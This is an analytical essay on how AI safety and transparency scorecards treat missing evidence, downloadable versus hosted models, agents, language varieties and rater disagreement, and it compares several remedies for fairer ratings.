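In the Future of Life Institute's safety index, publishing a leading model's weights counts against a company on protecting safeguards, because users can train the safeguards away. It counts in the company's favour on privacy, because a hospital, for example, can run the model without sending patients' data to anyone. Both judgements are reasonable, since the first concerns people whom a misused model might harm and the second concerns the model's users. But a panellist who combines them in one grade has to decide whose risk matters more, and readers don't see how the panellist made that decision.

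Wan and colleagues report that companies with downloadable flagship models score higher on transparency, with five such companies averaging 50 points and the other eight averaging 35. Publishing the weights earns one point, but IBM's score of 95 explains most of the gap. Without IBM, the other four companies with downloadable models average 39.

Questions about use might seem unfair to these companies, since they can't see what happens on other people's computers. Wan and colleagues partly allow for this. In one indicator, for example, they ask how much use comes from consumers and how much from businesses, but only across channels for which the developer has data. The results also suggest that a company with a downloadable model can answer such questions. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly report on AI, breaks the scores down by topic. IBM earned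 four of the five points for usage data with a downloadable model, while Google earned none with a hosted one. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are downloadable, also earned none. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses and may know its users better than a company whose models anyone can download anonymously.

### What a missing score is worth

Suppose a rater gives equal weight to disclosure and to how well the developer monitors use. A hosted model gets 50 for disclosure and 85 for monitoring, which average 67.5. A downloadable model gets 90 for disclosure, but its developer cannot monitor use, and the rater can handle this in several ways.

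| Treatment of monitoring | Downloadable model's score | What the rater assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 45 | Use that the developer cannot monitor is as risky as use that a developer neglects to monitor |
| Leave it out | 90 | The lack of monitoring adds no risk beyond what the disclosure score reflects |
| Give full marks | 95 | The model is as safe without monitoring as with perfect monitoring |

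The downloadable model scores 22.5 points lower than the hosted one in the first case and 22.5 points higher in the second. Leaving the indicator out is not neutral, because it has the same effect as giving the downloadable model 90 for monitoring. Its developer, which does no monitoring, would then get more credit for it than the hosted model's developer, which does it fairly well.

Counting the indicator as zero can also mislead. If a hospital runs the downloadable model on its own servers and its staff read the logs, the hospital is monitoring use even though the developer isn't, so a zero would greatly overstate the hospital's risk. A zero should be closer to accurate for a government worried that criminals will use the model to design a weapon, because criminals won't monitor themselves.

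The ranking also depends on the weights. Even with a zero for monitoring, the downloadable model would score higher overall if monitoring counted for less than 32% of the total. Alternatively, the rater could replace the indicator with one that applies to both models, such as how well anyone can detect and limit misuse. The downloadable model's developer might then earn points for testing, before release, what criminals could do with the model, or for giving hospitals monitoring software. The downloadable model would overtake the hosted one if it scored more than 45 on this indicator and the hosted model kept its 85.

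Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* presents the AI Pluralism Index, which rates how much influence people affected by AI have over it. Mushkani proposes publishing three scores when evidence is missing. The index team calculates one by counting the missing indicators as zero, one by leaving them out and one by giving them full marks. The team also reports coverage, the share of indicators for which it found evidence. Mushkani recommends using the lowest score for purchasing and safety-critical decisions, and the middle score, shown with the full range, for research.

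That range can be too wide for ranking companies. OpenAI scored 0.32 out of 1 on the roughly 40% of indicators that had evidence. If coverage was similar across the index's four main topics, OpenAI's range would run from about 0.13 to 0.73. The other companies had even lower coverage. A wide range is still less misleading than a single figure. OpenAI could narrow its range by publishing more, but the developer of the downloadable model couldn't, because no document would enable it to monitor private copies. Raters should therefore record "unknown" and "not applicable" separately.

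Kalkar and colleagues would let an assessor report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. This works well for an audit, but a leaderboard would need to leave the model unranked.

Missing results have already affected safety scores. The evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its panel included five safety tests on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.87, level with xAI's Grok 4.3. But the table lists Gemini's score on one of them, a test of social bias, as 0.00. The published average matches the average of its other four scores. Including the zero would have lowered it to 0.70 and placed Gemini seventh of the eight models tested. The zero may well be a technical fault, since even random guessing on a multiple-choice test should get some answers right. Leaving it out may have been correct, but the table doesn't explain the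 omission.

In another set of safety tests, where lower scores were better, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max averaged 56.3 and Google's model averaged 57.7. But Qwen's average left out a test of agents, which Qwen had not taken. Qwen would have needed a score of 64.5 or lower on that test to stay ahead of Google's model, and only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored that low.

### Chatbots and agents

The missing test matters because a model can resist abuse well in conversation but badly when it acts as an agent. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, Grok 4.3 scored 0.91 out of 1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87, where higher is better. On the test of agents, which included attempts to hijack them with planted instructions, Grok scored 90.1 and Gemini 68.0, where lower is better. The two tests used different attacks, so the change from chatbot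 to agent may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a buyer who chose an agent by its jailbreak score could have chosen the one that did worse on the agent test.

Agents are also harder to test consistently. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation in the results. Two agents built on the same model may have different tools, permissions and human supervisors. A tester has to either hold these constant, which makes the test less realistic, or report them with the score.

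A shared indicator can also give chatbots an unfair advantage. If a rater counts unauthorised actions, a chatbot that cannot act will get a perfect score and rank above a careful agent that made one mistake in 10,000 tasks. The result is accurate, but a buyer cannot use it to judge which system is better designed. A fairer comparison would cover only systems that can take the same actions.

### A general model and a hiring tool built on it

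Kalkar and colleagues point out that the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the screening may need an independent assessment. But an employer might assume that a good score for the model covers both uses.

Suppose a hiring company builds a tool on Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.99 on the social bias test. That test checks whether a model avoids stereotypes when it answers questions about people. If the company instructs the model to prefer applicants without employment gaps, the tool might select women much less often than men without the model ever expressing a stereotype. Applicants could then have good reason to complain about the tool even though the model's score was correct.

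An auditor of the hiring tool, in turn, has little reason to repeat tests of whether the model can help make a virus. The auditor needs the tool's instructions, the applicants' results and the rules for when a person can overrule the tool, and the model's developer may have none of these. The employer may not know how the developer trained the model.

Kalkar and colleagues cite a Michigan audit that was obstructed because information was split between organizations. The state's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system, and failed to give the state's auditor complete and reliable data on time. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make developers share relevant information with assessors of products built on their models.

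### English and other languages

Stanford HAI reports that a ranking based on English may not hold in Arabic. HELM Arabic has seven tests covering school and university subjects, grammar and safety issues specific to the region. Arabic.ai's LLM-X came first with a mean score of 0.86, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.82 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 0.81. But Arabic.ai helped develop HELM Arabic, and the lead is small, so testers with no stake in the result need to confirm it.

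Local models do not always win on local tests. In the Indic LLM Arena, where people compare models in more than 20 Indian languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 1,314 points and Google's Gemini 3 Flash was third with 1,288.

The evidence from Slovenia is stronger because testers assessed the same commonsense reasoning in both standard Slovenian and the dialect of Cerkno, a small town in western Slovenia.

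| Model | Standard Slovenian | Cerkno dialect | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% | 11.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% | 33.4 |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets about half of them right, and Mistral's and Meta's models did barely better than that in the dialect. These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but a buyer can't infer a model's ability in one variety of a language from its score in another. A Cerkno hospital that chose a medicines chatbot by its results in standard Slovenian might give its patients a system that doesn't understand them.

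This result also supports part of the case for uniform criteria. The testers found the gap because they tested the same skill in both varieties. An easier test for the dialect, meant to be fair to the models, might have hidden it. A rater should therefore use the same criterion for every language and publish a separate score for each. An average would hide the gap, especially if most of the questions were in English.

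### Why ratings of companies' conduct disagree

Investors have used competing ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct for decades. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, mainly for 2014. Correlations between pairs of ESG raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings moved exactly together. The correlation for credit ratings was about 0.99.

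To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They calculated each agency's score for each company in each category, then estimated how the agency combined those scores into its overall rating. This let them split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement, 56%.** Agencies judged the same quality with different evidence. One might rate labour practices by how many workers leave and another by how many sue.
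- **Scope, 38%.** Agencies covered different qualities. One might include lobbying when another does not.
- **Weights, 6%.** Agencies gave the same quality a different importance.

They also found a "rater effect". An agency that scored a company highly in one category was more likely to score it highly in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after the researchers accounted for the company and the category.

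Nobody appears to have done the same calculation for AI ratings, and the shares could differ. But differences in scope are easy to find. Artificial Analysis publishes an Openness Index that gives credit for downloadable weights as well as for disclosure. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked last among the 14 models from that index that Stanford HAI shows, below Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. On the Transparency Index, which covers much more than access to the model, Anthropic scored 46 points and Meta scored 31.

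A rater effect could also influence AI ratings. Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the AI Safety Index, perhaps because it is more careful than its rivals in most respects. But a panellist who admires its research might also rate its governance generously. The institute could test for this by removing company names from some of the evidence, though experts would probably recognise much of it.

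If AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, getting raters to agree on weights would achieve little while they measure different things. Berg and colleagues suggest having companies report the same facts in the same form and adopting a shared list of categories, which would let investors trace a disagreement to its source. Raters could use the same list and still reach different ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves, because this would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate and would discourage improvement. They also found that ESG scores contain useful information despite the noise.

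Several AI ratings are probably better than one official grade, provided each rater explains what it measures. If two raters disagree, readers have a reason to look at the evidence. Agreement is reassuring only if the raters gathered evidence separately, since raters who use the same faulty benchmark will make the same mistake.

How much raters are likely to agree depends on what they are judging. Berg (2025), in the short research summary *Aggregate Confusion*, notes that disagreement over ESG ratings will persist because they lack the single measurable outcome that credit ratings have. Raters testing whether a chatbot gave a lethal dose should come to agree, because a pharmacist can check the answer. There is no comparable check for whether a system is "responsible" or "safe", so two careful raters could disagree about that indefinitely.

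### Do AI scorecards favour certain companies?

A consumer company could object that the Transparency Index favors companies that sell to other businesses, since IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places. Wan and colleagues attribute the differences in scores mostly to how much each company prioritizes transparency, and add that companies that put more effort into working with the index score considerably higher. This is a fair reply to a charge of deliberate bias, but business customers often ask for documents that also earn points, so a consumer company may have to do more extra work to get the same score.

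The evidence of national bias in that index is weak. American companies average 43 points and the others 35.5, but without IBM the American average is 36.5. Even a large gap would not prove bias, because American companies might really disclose more. A better test would be to have researchers repeat the searches in local languages and count the points the English-language search missed. Mushkani acknowledges that the AI Pluralism Index has a similar bias towards English documents and well-resourced organisations.

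Chinese companies have a stronger argument that the AI Safety Index treats them unfairly, because it gives credit for signing the European Union's code of practice and for reporting to the G7, and China belongs to neither body. The Future of Life Institute replies that its grading scales are absolute, regardless of a company's size or location. It also gives panellists a summary of Chinese regulation so that they don't mistake compliance with national rules for a lack of safety work. One of the seven panellists, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

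This summary may help, but it raises the question of whether it is fair to credit companies for doing what the law requires. Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content, so the index records Chinese companies as having watermarks, while an American company has to choose to add them. Someone who wants to know whether the public can recognise fake images should count required and voluntary watermarks equally, but someone who wants to know which company cares more about safety might not. Panellists also seem to have applied the context unevenly. According to the institute, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all lack a published safety framework, and their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- for safety frameworks and DeepSeek received an F.

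The institute's results at least don't suggest a simple preference for one region. Its three overall F grades went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, and the European company, Mistral, came last.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that new laws and assessors concentrate on catastrophes and on the few companies that build the most advanced models, and neglect common harms in workplaces, schools and public services. A bill that Anthropic reportedly drafted sets thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a hiring tool could unfairly reject thousands of people without coming near either. Two of the paper's four authors work at Humane Intelligence and would gain work if assessments covered more kinds of harm, but the paper is right that coverage is narrow. Illinois's audits, for example, concern only catastrophic risk.

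The Future of Life Institute defends its attention to extreme risks by arguing that planning for them is urgent and that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. For the July edition, it also added indicators for serious incidents and military use to its section on current harms.

If existential safety were removed from the index and the other five domain grades counted equally, Anthropic's average would rise from 2.55 to 2.80 and OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.26, but all nine companies would stay in the same order. The institute's concern with extreme risk therefore makes the industry look worse but does little to favour one company over another. This doesn't answer Kalkar and colleagues' objection, because a job applicant would learn nothing about a hiring tool from any of the six domains.

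### What each remedy gives up

Raters could respond to these problems in four main ways, and could combine them.

| Remedy | What readers can still compare | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| A common core with added modules | Every system on the core, and similar systems on the modules they share | One complete ranking of all systems |
| A profile instead of one grade | Any two systems on each quality that applies to both | An overall winner |
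| Criteria set by risk and use | Systems with the same use | The meaning of a "pass" across different uses |
| Findings limited to an evaluation boundary | Systems tested in closely matching versions and conditions | Rankings of companies or model families, and many comparisons over time |

A common core of criteria could cover matters that apply to every developer, such as identifying the version on sale, accepting reports of faults and disclosing serious incidents. Separate modules would then cover monitoring for hosted models, unauthorised actions for agents and selection rates for hiring tools. The rater would need to assign modules by published rules, since developers would otherwise choose the easiest. The core might also be so basic that every large company passes it.

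A profile would show the hosted model as 50 for disclosure and 85 for monitoring, and the downloadable one as 90 and "not applicable". This is more useful to the hospital than an average of 67.5 for the first and either 45 or 90 for the second, depending on whether "not applicable" counts as zero or is left out. A profile also shows trade-offs that a single grade hides. Stanford HAI reports recent studies in which training that improved one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. But journalists may calculate their own average, and a profile may put less pressure on companies than a ranking would. American college applicants responded to published ranks, but not when the same data was listed alphabetically.

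Setting criteria by risk and use would direct effort to where mistakes matter most. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which systems need independent assessment. Their criteria include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how independently the system acts, how vulnerable the affected people are and whether they can contest a decision. A system's use also affects which test is relevant. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack. The ordinary-use rating might be the better guide for a tool that only a hospital's pharmacists can open, and the result under attack might be better for a public chatbot. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to classify each use, and New York's hiring law shows the risk of letting employers do this themselves.

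The strictest remedy is the evaluation boundary. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to specify the version and its components, the permitted uses, the users and affected people, the data and outside tools, the human controls, and anything the assessor left out. The finding would apply only within those limits. A favourable result for the medicines chatbot in a Ljubljana hospital would not automatically apply to one in Cerkno, and it would need review when the developer updated the model.

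This rule would prevent a developer from using a narrow result to advertise a whole product range. It would also take a lot of work. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at leading labs, so an assessor might barely finish one report before having to start the next. Taken literally, the rule would also leave buyers with hundreds of findings and no way to choose between products.

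Assessors could make their findings somewhat more comparable by describing every boundary in the same format. A buyer could then see that two chatbots faced the same questions in the same language but that only one had a pharmacist checking its answers. Kalkar and colleagues propose a structured public statement with each finding, which could serve this purpose. They also propose approving assessors only for defined kinds of work, so an expert in classroom tutors could not automatically assess hacking tools.

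For most buyers, the best compromise seems to be a core set of criteria for all systems, with added modules for different kinds of system and the results published as a profile of separate scores. Decisions that could put someone out of work or harm their health also require a finding about the particular system and setting. A single overall grade is easiest to defend when the systems do the same job, the same indicators apply to all of them, and reasonable changes to the weights do not change the ranking.
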